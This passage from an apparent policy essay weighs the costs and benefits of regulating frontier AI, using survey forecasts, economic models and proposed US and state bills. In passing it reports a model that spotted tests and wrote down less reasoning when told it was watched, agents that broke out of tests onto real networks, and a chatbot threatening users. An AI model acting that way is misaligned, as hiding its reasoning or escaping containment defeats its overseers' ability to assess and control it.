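| 330 million | $4.7 quadrillion | 1 in 47,000 | 1 in 4,700 |
| 33 million | $469 trillion | 1 in 4,700 | 1 in 470 |
| 1 million | $14.2 trillion | 1 in 140 | 1 in 14 |
| 50 | $710 million | None is enough | None is enough |

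The event in the last row is close to the smallest that laws in California, New York and Illinois define as catastrophic. A rule costing $100 billion would have to prevent about 140 events of that size to pay for itself, so the argument for expensive regulation depends almost entirely on much larger disasters.

The cost of regulation includes what people lose when a useful technology arrives late, which can be much more than companies spend on compliance. If a rule delayed by one year a medical advance that would have saved 10,000 American lives, the delay alone would cost $142 billion. Because that loss consists of deaths, a supporter of regulation can't dismiss it as lost profit.

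A rule can also raise the risk elsewhere. Suppose it makes a catastrophe caused by American companies less likely by 1 in 10,000, but drives some development to countries with laxer rules, adding a risk of 1 in 20,000. The net reduction is 1 in 20,000, worth $234 billion, which still justifies a rule costing $100 billion. If the added risk is 1 in 12,000, the net reduction is only 1 in 60,000, worth $78 billion, which is less than the rule costs. If the added risk is above 1 in 10,000, the rule does harm even if it costs nothing. Misjudging the risk from foreign developers can therefore matter more than misjudging the cost of compliance.

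Christiano's disagreement with the sceptical reader hardly matters for a rule this cheap. If the starting risk is 10%, a tenfold cut removes nine percentage points and a cut of one fifth removes two, which is still about 900 times the break-even reduction. But both were discussing strict measures under international coordination, which would cost far more than $100 billion. A reporting requirement can't be assumed to bring the same benefits as a worldwide regime that can halt development.

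### Shulman and Thornley's case for spending

People who argue for preventing extinction often appeal to longtermism, the view that making the distant future go well is a moral priority. On this view, even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction is worth a great deal, because trillions of people might live in the future if we survive. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that a government can justify much more prevention with the methods it already uses for road safety.

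One estimate of the risk defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. It uses the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 17% over the century, or about 1.85% per decade if spread evenly. Since the world has fewer than 9 billion people, each American's risk of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years is about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

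Shulman and Thornley then consider a set of measures including vaccine research, monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They project that these would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade and reduce the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the bottom of the range the Department of Transportation gave for 2021, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. They assume that the government pays everything at the start and that the benefit comes only after ten years. Discounted by 7% a year, the benefit is $646 billion, well above the cost.

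About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive in 2025. Even if only those people are counted, the benefit is $517 billion. With the inputs Shulman and Thornley think are more reasonable, including a reduction in risk of half a percentage point, the benefit is over 20 times the cost.

The weak point is the estimated reduction in risk. They ask readers to imagine a large number of worlds that fit the available evidence about this one, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. This seems plausible, but it is a judgement. With their cautious inputs, the programme fails if the true reduction is below about 0.06 percentage points.

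Shulman and Thornley's result doesn't transfer easily to a law that restricts AI. Most of the money in their programme goes to pandemics, and AI gets up to $10 billion for work on safety and governance. Research costs money, but restricting a technology also means losing whatever it would have achieved. They list very cautious regulation of technology among the burdens that a strongly longtermist government might impose, because people alive now could miss out on better goods and cures for diseases.

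Shulman and Thornley leave longtermism out of their argument partly because it would demand too much of people today. A government that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelming would have to accept extreme sacrifices, such as cutting pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies, for minute reductions in risk. Voters would reject this, but they would accept a policy based on what people will pay for their own safety. Shulman and Thornley argue that such a policy would reduce the risk of existential catastrophe by almost as much. Supporters of immediate AI regulation who care about future generations therefore don't need their opponents to share that concern.

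### Jones's model of how much to spend

The economist Charles Jones asks a similar question about AI alone in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of its economic output in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. This is some evidence of what people will sacrifice, though Jones does not claim that it was the right amount. If a life is worth $10 million, the average American would pay $100,000, more than a year's output per person, to avoid a 1% risk of death.

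In the model, a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing the risk from AI. After a period of about ten years, AI either causes extinction or doesn't, and if it doesn't, people live out their lives. The best share of income to spend on safety, s, satisfies:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here δ (delta) is the probability of extinction, v is the value of a person's remaining life as a multiple of current annual consumption, and η (eta) is the effectiveness of spending, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. If δ is 1%, η is 0.01 and v is 180, the right-hand side is 0.018, so the person should spend about 1.8% of income.

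Jones then works out cases in which effectiveness changes with the amount spent. In the main case, money can never remove more than half of a 1% risk, and spending an entire year's output would remove half of that removable part. The optimal spending is then 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different inputs and no weight on future generations. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of output a year. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the simulations and zero in a third, where the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it.

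The headline figures look too high by Jones's own valuation. Spending 15.8% of $85,000, the average output per person, for ten years costs about $134,000. That lowers risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model seems to compare ten years of spending with the benefit of one year's consumption, which makes safety look about ten times cheaper than it is. Under ordinary accounting, the first dollar spent in the main case buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the person should spend nothing.

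The simpler calculation from the value of life still holds after this correction. People who would pay $100,000 to escape a 1% risk could spend close to 6% of their income on it each year for two decades, but only if the money removed the whole risk. So even without counting future generations, large sacrifices to avoid a 1% risk make sense if they work. A rule that makes a few companies behave more carefully might achieve more per dollar than general spending on safety, but Jones doesn't estimate that.

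Jones also assumes that companies will develop AI. In earlier work, Jones asked how much risk AI's benefits could justify, and found that people might sensibly accept fairly large risks if AI also reduced deaths from other causes. Opponents of restriction can therefore also appeal to the lives of people alive today. Jones still thinks that AI companies' actions have huge externalities and that the result without intervention is almost certainly inefficient. At the end of the paper, Jones asks whether governments should tax the chips used for AI and spend the revenue on safety research, which would leave companies free to decide what to build.

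### Whether anyone knows the probability

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can supply the probabilities needed to calculate expected risk. Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from the records of similar drivers, but nothing like extinction by AI has ever happened. Astronomers can estimate the risk from a giant asteroid because they understand the physics and have seen thousands of smaller impacts. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop and how people will govern it.

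That leaves forecasters' judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting other events) put it at 0.38%. A later project brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group predicted a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 and the sceptical group predicted 0.12%.

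A forecaster can rate every one-in-a-million danger at 1% and still have an excellent track record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a number below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that this forecaster was worse. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that people who already fear AI are more likely to take up forecasting. This self-selection is even stronger among specialists. In February 2026, 59 people working on existential risk and AI safety gave a median estimate of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, but most of them had presumably chosen that work because they took the danger seriously.

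The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examined 38 of the tournament's short-term questions that now have answers, and found no correlation between forecasters' accuracy and their beliefs about long-term risk. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor, but the same results weaken their advice to prefer superforecasters if one has to trust anyone. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while experts had given 8.6%, and AI reached it in July of that year.

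Narayanan and Kapoor also object on political grounds. They think a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If officials stop a company from releasing a model that anyone could download and modify, they owe the company and its users an explanation based on more than a forecaster's hunch. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help on balance even if the risk turned out to be negligible. They reject restrictions on development, which they think are likely to increase the risk.

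In reply, Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, argues that nobody can avoid estimating risk. Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, points out that calling a risk negligible, or saying that restrictions would increase it, is also a forecast, though a vaguer one. Her example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Metaculus users put the chance of an invasion before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021 and at 70% by 11 February 2022, while news articles contradicted one another. The numbers were clearly useful there, but Russia had attacked Ukraine before, and the forecasters learned the answer within weeks. Extinction from AI has no such precedent, and forecasts of it can't be checked so quickly.

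A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that if nobody knows the risk, nobody can be confident that it is low, so policies should also work if it turns out to be high.

If the sceptical group's 0.12% is right and the catastrophe would kill every American, a rule costing $100 billion passes the break-even test by removing only about 2% of the risk. If the deaths would come fifty years from now, discounting raises that share to about 8% at a rate of 3% a year, and to about half at 7%. If the true risk is one in a million, removing all of it is worth only $4.7 billion, so the rule fails the test. A cheap rule can therefore pass even when estimates of the risk differ more than a hundredfold, though not at every number a reasonable sceptic might propose.

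The newest survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), also covers smaller disasters. It collected estimates from experts and superforecasters in May and June. The median expert estimated a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster estimated 70%. The two groups are fairly close here, but the smallest of these events could not justify an expensive rule.

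The survey also asked about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert put the chance at 0.08% by that year and 2% by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work by 2030, the figures rise to 1% and 10%. If the catastrophe killed exactly a tenth of Americans, a $100 billion rule would have to remove more than a quarter of the risk up to 2030 to be worth its cost in the slow case, but only about a fiftieth in the fast one. The value of such a rule therefore depends a good deal on how quickly AI improves, and forecasters can at least check their predictions of that against events.

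None of these surveys estimates how much a given rule would reduce the risk. Another reader of the essay pointed out that policymakers need that number, and that AI has no clear baseline without precautions. For an asteroid, the baseline is what would happen if nobody tried to deflect it, but AI companies already try to make their systems controllable because customers want products that do what they are told. The reader concluded that probabilities are useless here. That goes too far, because an estimate of the total risk limits how much any rule could achieve. Still, supporters of a rule have to explain how it would change what developers do, which can't be learned from surveys about catastrophe.

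### Whether a huge loss can justify any rule

Narayanan and Kapoor compare some arguments about extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal happiness outweighs any earthly sacrifice. If the loss is infinite, any chance of preventing it justifies anything. A finite loss of $4.7 quadrillion can be misused similarly, because someone could defend almost any rule costing $100 billion by claiming that it surely has a one in 47,000 chance of saving the country.

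But an opponent can say the same about abolishing the rule, since the rule might slow down careful companies and let a careless one take the lead. Without evidence for either claim, the size of the loss can't decide between them, because a larger loss raises the harm of increasing the risk as much as the benefit of reducing it. A large loss is therefore a good reason to investigate a rule that might work, but the case for adopting it needs evidence about its effects. For example, tests that find a dangerous ability, or records of companies failing to switch on safeguards, give some reason to think that a specific requirement would prevent a specific failure.

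A rule can also pass the test and still be a bad choice. Suppose a reporting law costs $10 billion and reduces the risk by 1 in 10,000, while a licensing system costs $200 billion and reduces it by 1 in 9,000. The licensing system prevents an expected loss of $521 billion, so it is much better than doing nothing and easily passes. But it costs $190 billion more than the reporting law and prevents only $52 billion more in expected losses. These numbers are invented, and a real licensing system might be far more effective. Still, they show how expected risk can justify regulating at once without justifying the most restrictive rule available.

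### What Christiano thought such a state would do

Christiano thought that governments which shared his view of the risk should already have policies that would often lead to temporary pauses or slowdowns. For example, they could require developers to add further protective measures before training models larger than those that existed in 2023. Some of these measures, such as much better risk evaluations or information security, might take a fairly long time, which would delay larger training runs. Governments could instead limit how fast effective training compute grows, which would give society longer to adapt and make surprises less likely.

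He thought an immediate pause in AI development would be the safest course in an ideal world, but he judged the risk in 2023 low enough that a company or country could defensibly continue if it had a good plan to detect and respond to growing danger. In the longer run he wanted international coordination, and he thought it could reasonably include export controls against countries that refused to take part.

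These are much stronger measures than the transparency laws that American states have since passed, and they could cost far more than $100 billion if they held back a useful technology for years. Suppose they cost $10 trillion. If they cut the risk of AI killing every American from 10% to 1%, the benefit would be over $400 trillion, far more than the cost. If the risk is 0.12%, as the sceptical forecasters thought, eliminating it would be worth $5.6 trillion, which is less than the cost.

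## Acting now or waiting for evidence

Someone who accepts that the risk is large may still want to wait. The break-even test compares passing a rule with never passing it, but a government can also pass the same rule in two years, when it knows more. Option value is what the government gains by keeping that choice open. Suppose a rule costs 10 and prevents harm worth 30, but only if a suspected danger is real, which has a 30% chance. Passing the rule today has an expected value of 0.3 × 30 − 10 = −1. If the government first finds out whether the danger is real and passes the rule only if it is, the expected value is 0.3 × (30 − 10) = 6. This advantage shrinks if the harm may happen during the wait, and it disappears if the government learns nothing by waiting.

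This difficulty is called the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who described it in 1980. Governments can easily regulate a new technology because few people depend on it, but they don't yet know what the rules should target. By the time the harm is clear, businesses and customers rely on the technology and resist change. For example, a law modelled on the first responsible scaling policies of 2023 would not have covered the break-ins of 2026, which began in tests. The period when regulation is easy can also be short. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch.

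### What waiting costs

Even after evidence arrives, a law takes time to pass and take effect. Suppose it takes a year to pass and another 18 months to take effect, which is how long Illinois gave developers to prepare for its audits. If the chance of a catastrophe is 0.5% a year, the chance of one before the law takes effect is about 1.2% for a government that starts today and about 2.2% for one that first waits two years for evidence.

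A year is optimistic for Congress. Wiblin points out in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that a bill needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and that overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. If Trump vetoes every strong bill and the next president signs one on taking office in January 2029, the law takes effect in mid-2030, after about 1.8% of risk has passed.

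But a slow legislature is also slow to repeal bad laws. Winter and Bullock note in *Radical Optionality* (2026) that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, and that regulation tends to be harder to change than people expect.

To compare the two dangers, suppose Congress can pass a rule costing $10 billion a year either now or in two years. A good rule cuts the yearly chance of catastrophe from 0.5% to 0.4%, and a bad one prevents nothing. In two years Congress will know which rule is good and can pass it even if it has already passed a bad one, but the bad one stays in force until Congress repeals it. If the catastrophe would kill a million Americans, a loss of $14.2 trillion, the good rule prevents $14.2 billion of expected loss a year. Having it two years earlier is worth 2 × ($14.2 billion − $10 billion), or $8.4 billion. A bad rule that lasts ten years costs $100 billion.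 Acting now is therefore better than waiting only if the chance of passing a bad rule is below about 8%. The table gives this limit for other cases.

| Americans killed | Limit if a bad rule lasts ten years | Limit if a bad rule lasts one year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 8% | 46% |
| 33 million | 90% | 99% |
| 330 million | 99% | 99.9% |

For the smallest of these catastrophes, whether to act now depends on how quickly Congress can undo a mistake. A rule that expires after a year unless Congress renews it would be worth trying even with close to a 50% chance of failure. For the largest catastrophes, waiting makes sense only if the rule is nearly certain to fail.

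These limits assume that a bad rule has no effect. If it raised the risk as much as a good rule lowers it, and lasted ten years, the limit for 330 million deaths would fall from 99% to about 17%. The example also assumes that Congress will learn how to write a good rule by waiting two years, which may be too optimistic. For an irreversible harm such as extinction, the clearest evidence would be the catastrophe itself, which would come too late to act on.

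### How quickly to adopt a risky technology

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study the same choice in an economic model. Each sector of an economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to be disastrous. If the disaster comes, some sectors that have switched cannot switch back, and the damage in them grows with the technology's power. Every year without a disaster makes people more confident that there won't be one. Before a disaster, a sector should use the new technology only if:

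extra output now > chance of disaster now × chance of being stuck × loss from being stuck

Adoption of a risky new technology should start slowly and speed up as confidence in its safety grows. In one worked example, there is a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, in which case the disaster arrives after 20 years on average. Half the sectors that had switched to the technology would then be unable to switch back, and would suffer yearly damage of one to five times their output. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one grows by 3.8%, it should take almost 60. Confidence builds slowly in this example, because 20 years without a disaster would lower the estimated chance that the technology is disastrous only from 20% to about 8%.

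A more powerful technology should spread more slowly if the damage it could do is large and grows in proportion to its power. Where people can't stop using the technology, more power means more damage, while a few years' delay gives up little compared with a long future of fast growth.

Companies in the model adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, because harmful uses can be profitable. AI disinformation, for example, could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. A separate tax for each sector would correct both problems, but officials would have to know the likely damage in every sector. A cruder rule that bars the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date can still do better than no regulation.

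The 40 to 60 years is not a timetable for AI. Acemoglu and Lensman stress that the true values of their inputs are hugely uncertain. Their model is also about adoption, while Christiano wanted rules on development. An AI agent that breaks out of a test can do harm before any business has adopted it. They also assume that society learns about the danger over time, even if nobody uses the technology.

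Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, drops this last assumption and often reaches the opposite conclusion. If regulators discover harms only by watching people use AI, they learn nothing by delaying. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but there is a 30% chance that it also does damage of 4 in each. The damage becomes visible after the first period. Using AI fully in the first period has an expected value of 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2. If the government can withdraw AI once damage appears, there is also a 70% chance of gaining 1 in the second period, so the total is 0.5 and adopting AI at once is worthwhile. If the government can't withdraw it, the second period also has an expected value of −0.2, and the total is −0.4.

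Both kinds of learning happen with frontier AI. Anthropic found Mythos's hacking ability before releasing the model, but it learned how its models behave on real networks because a test accidentally gave them access to one. How a company releases its model partly determines whether a mistake is reversible. The company can shut down a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded. Gans's case for speed is much weaker for downloadable models, and it fails for a harm such as a pandemic, which continues after the model is shut down.

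### Who has to produce the evidence

Waiting is useful only if somebody gathers evidence in the meantime. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that if governments demand strong evidence before they regulate at all, that evidence may never appear. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write dangers down, because an opponent could use the documents in court. A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986, and those successes made engineers more likely to neglect warnings.

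Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence to a tactic of industries that faced rules on tobacco, acid rain and climate change. Those industries promoted biased science and insisted that there wasn't yet enough evidence to act. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to do nothing about tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". They point out that a 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy did not disclose that five of its seventeen authors had ties to companies. This history is a good reason to check who is asking for more evidence, but it doesn't show that AI is dangerous, because an industry facing a false alarm would ask for evidence too.

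Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation governs how they work, like a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet. Casper and colleagues accept that scientific uncertainty can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they consider it a reason to adopt process regulation immediately, because that produces the missing information. Their 15 goals include a register of frontier models, outside risk assessments, reports on computing power, written shutdown procedures and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025 the United States had fully met only one, by having a government AI institute. State transparency laws have since at least partly met several others.

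Some of their opponents hold views close to theirs. In the 2024 article, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen others ask for a high standard of evidence only before "highly committal" policy. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, is stricter and wants no departure from existing regulation until researchers understand how much risk AI adds to that of ordinary computer systems. Researchers will have difficulty learning this if the companies with the relevant data don't have to share it.

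The best reply to Casper and colleagues is that rules written too early sometimes go wrong. Winter and Bullock give the example of the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which regulated home taping just before personal computers made most of the act obsolete. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after legislators passed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on another model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock's gravest example is nuclear energy, where they think excessive regulation has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution that more reactors could have prevented.

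Thresholds based on the computing power used in training may fail in a similar way. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, points out that developers can also improve a model by letting it reason for longer before it answers, which may not count towards such thresholds. Pretraining has continued to produce gains, contrary to what Caputo expected, but the thresholds still miss this other source of progress.

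Process regulation can also be poorly targeted. California requires developers to report safety incidents, but its definition of an incident apparently leaves out all four of Anthropic's break-ins. A reporting rule like this imposes little burden, but legislators who receive no reports may conclude that nothing is going wrong.

### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid restrictive rules for now and prepare to regulate well later. They call this optionality "radical" because they would spend almost unlimited money on it. If AI might change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, they argue, a measure with a 95% chance of being wasted can still be worth its cost. What they want to avoid is slowing innovation. Their measures include these:

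- Developers would report test results and security precautions confidentially to a federal office. Winter and Bullock say that a rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.
- Auditors would check whether a company's safety plan is adequate, as well as whether the company follows it.
- Employees could report serious dangers to a federal agency even if nobody had broken a law.
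- Congress would give CAISI a permanent legal basis and more money. Britain's equivalent gets about ten times as much.
- The government would write security standards for AI developers and could require federal contractors to meet them.
- A reserve corps of experts from private companies could advise officials in an emergency.
- An agency would define which models the rules cover, so that it could update the definition without a new statute.

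Most of these measures would help under almost any view of the risk. Winter and Bullock see no realistic chance of a treaty banning frontier development in the near future, so they tell supporters of stricter regulation to back these measures anyway.

The plan is weakest when somebody has to use the option. Winter and Bullock leave out broader emergency powers because an administration could abuse them. But without those powers, an agency that discovers a danger it has no authority to stop must ask Congress for a law, and the two and a half years in the earlier example begin only then. Better staff and information would make the law more accurate but wouldn't help Congress pass it much faster.

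### Laws that wait for a trigger

An if-then law, which would bind developers only when a model crosses a threshold, could give an agency that authority in advance. For example, Congress could require that, once CAISI finds that a model can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, every developer of a comparable model install effective safeguards or withdraw it within three months. At a yearly risk of 0.5%, those three months would carry a risk of only about 0.1%, though the yearly risk would presumably be higher once such models existed. People who disagree about the danger could support the same law, because those who think the threshold is far away would expect it to cost very little.

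The EU's AI Act comes fairly close to tying legal duties to a capability threshold. It places extra duties on general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", which the European Commission can identify. But it also presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and Caputo expects this number to decide most cases because it is easier to apply. The American state laws also use a model's size, and no legal duty starts when a model reaches a capability threshold.

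Legislators have proposed few laws with a real capability trigger, probably because the tests are unclear. Anthropic struggled to apply its own thresholds, and a law would need clearer ones, since a developer facing an expensive duty could go to court to challenge a finding that its model had crossed them. Rodriguez, in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that OpenAI's model Astra could tell about half the time that it was in a test. When testers told Astra that someone was reading its reasoning, it wrote down much less of that reasoning. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A law that required proof of danger would not have stopped the release.

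Congress could reverse the burden of proof, as Anthropic did in its policy in 2024, so that the duty applies unless the developer shows its model is below the threshold. Because the tests are so uncertain, such a law might apply to most frontier models from the first day, and it would lose the support of people who had expected to wait.

If-then laws also have few natural supporters. People who want to slow AI down now gain little from a rule that may never apply, and opponents of regulation see a restriction that an agency could activate with a single finding. Winter and Bullock recommend such rules as one way to stay flexible, but they note that the Supreme Court has recently limited how much authority Congress can delegate to agencies.

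A law might work better if its condition were about safeguards, because inspectors can check those more easily than a model's abilities. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing the weights of American models. He suggests that Congress could require companies to fix this before they train more powerful models, which is the kind of condition Christiano proposed in 2023.

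### Development abroad and stored computing power

Even a well-aimed rule may fail if dangerous development just moves elsewhere. Winter and Bullock doubt that restricting AI in democracies would make a catastrophe less likely in the long run, because research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian states. This objection is weaker against the EU's rules, which apply to foreign companies that sell in Europe, so a developer can't escape them by moving its data centres. It is stronger against a national ban on large training runs, because developers could carry out the same runs in another country.

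Christiano raised this objection to a pause in the West alone, but not to a lasting global pause that also covered computing hardware. He also worried that if factories kept making chips during a Western pause, companies would have much more computing power when it ended.

Suppose the computing power available for training grows threefold a year. After a two-year pause, a company could train its next model with nine times as much as it used for its last one. Without the pause, it would probably have trained a model with three times as much first, and the problems with that model might have served as a warning.

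This argument assumes that people keep buying chips during a pause. One critic of Christiano replied that building ever larger models drives investment in chips, so a pause would slow chip production too. But Rodriguez notes that people could keep using existing models if companies stopped building stronger ones, and running those models also takes chips. Some computing power would therefore build up, though probably less than if training had continued. Christiano also suggested limiting how fast training compute may grow, which would make a sudden jump less likely because companies could put new chips to use gradually.

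A global pause would need China's cooperation, and China's reaction to a proposed slowdown in 2026 was not encouraging. In September Amodei proposed that American companies slow down together with companies in other democracies, and that China eventually join some form of international coordination. Alberto, who writes the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*, reports that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold China back with "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" and shut it out of global AI governance. China might be more open to an agreement it had helped to write, but under Amodei's plan it would join after the democracies.

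The Mint opinion column *Data-centre slowdown* predicts that Chinese models will stay only a few months behind the leading American ones unless the United States gets better at keeping advanced chips from China. Wiblin thinks both parties in Congress would support stricter export controls, and that these would strengthen America's position if it ever wanted a treaty. The controls would also make it harder for development to move to China. But Global Times objects to such technological barriers, so they could make China less willing to negotiate.

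The warning about displacement also depends on American progress staying in America. If China can steal the weights of the best American models, an American company that speeds up to keep its lead is improving China's models too.

### Slowing down or building resilience

Some researchers who have long opposed drastic rules now see some value in slowing down. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to take decades to transform the economy. They wanted governments to make reducing uncertainty a major goal, and warned that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI was an ordinary technology. In November 2026 they joined Bommasani, who had led the 2024 article on evidence, to found STABL, a research organisation.

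Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe advanced AI as transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology, and that this will determine how quickly it has effects. They accept that slowing change "can buy valuable time", but object to protecting the status quo for its own sake, which they think opponents of self-driving cars are doing. They also want better evidence on whether AI can automate AI research. In their first test, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents had produced.

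Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, to become central to managing AI risks. This approach would avoid several of the problems with regulation. A city that can detect a new pathogen early is safer whether the model behind the attack came from California or China, and nobody has to decide beforehand which models are dangerous.

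But their argument about slow adoption is more reassuring about the economy than about attacks, because a terrorist who gets help from a model doesn't have to wait for hospitals or companies to reorganise. Resilience also takes time to build. A vaccine factory that takes five years to finish can't supply vaccines for a pandemic in the fourth year.

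## The powers that proposed laws would give officials

The bills now in Congress would give officials control over AI companies, unlike vaccine factories and pathogen monitoring. The bills differ in who could stop a model, on what evidence and for how long. Seven questions apply to each bill: whom it covers, what triggers the power, who decides, what that person may order, what penalty follows, how the company can appeal, and when the power expires. The answers often change between versions of a bill, so the date of each version matters.

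### Two proposals from 2024

In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a model bill called the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. No member of Congress introduced it, but it and a California bill prompted much of the complaint about sweeping new powers. It would have created a federal agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, and sorted AI systems into tiers of concern, mainly by the computing power used to train them. Developers of systems in the upper tiers would have needed permits for several stages of work, including training and deployment. Makers of narrow tools, such as fraud detectors, could have used a short exemption form. Other applicants would have had to persuade the agency that their precautions were adequate before going ahead.

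The bill would also have given the agency's administrator emergency powers. If a system seemed to pose a major security risk, the administrator could have ordered work on it to stop and seized equipment. An emergency declared by the administrator alone would soon have lapsed unless the president confirmed it. People who broke the rules could have gone to prison.

California's SB 1047 was a much weaker bill, even as Senator Scott Wiener first drafted it in February 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and others that could be expected to perform about as well. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to determine that it would lack hazardous abilities, or else take precautions that included being able to shut it down completely. Developers would have certified their compliance every year, under penalty of perjury, to a new Frontier Model Division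 in the state's Department of Technology, but the division could not have refused anyone permission to train or release a model. If a developer broke the law, the attorney general could have sued, and a judge could have ordered a shutdown or imposed a fine of up to 10% of the cost of training the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

By the end of August 2024 legislators had removed the division and the threat of perjury. A nine-member board would instead have updated the definition of a covered model, and a model now also had to cost more than $100 million to train to be covered. Developers had to take "reasonable care", a familiar standard from negligence law, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. The heavy fines applied only if a violation caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety. The final bill still barred developers from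 releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. But in every version of the bill, which Governor Newsom eventually vetoed, an official who wanted to stop a release had to convince a judge.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a much longer draft from June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. That draft would have formally established CAISI in the Commerce Department, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The Institute for Law & AI recommended against passing the draft, but thought a similar bill that overrode fewer state laws and gave federal officials somewhat stronger powers would be an excellent first step. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at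 tech pace* describes it as the core of the June draft without the sections on the workforce and research. It is pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*.

The 22 July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives larger developers more duties. Any company that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A company must also publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an auditor every year if, over the past three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. If its revenue was above $5 billion and its spending above $10 billion, it must let an independent verification organization (a private body licensed by the government) assess whether its precautions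 are adequate.

A company would have to publish a framework only if it exceeded both the revenue and the spending thresholds, so a laboratory that spends billions on research but sells almost nothing would be exempt. Officials could not extend the requirement to such a laboratory without a new statute, because they can raise the thresholds but not lower them.

The definition of an incident is wider than in the state laws. It includes loss of control, even if nobody is hurt, and unauthorized access to a model's weights. Developers would probably have had to report at least some of this year's break-ins, most of which apparently fall outside California's definition.

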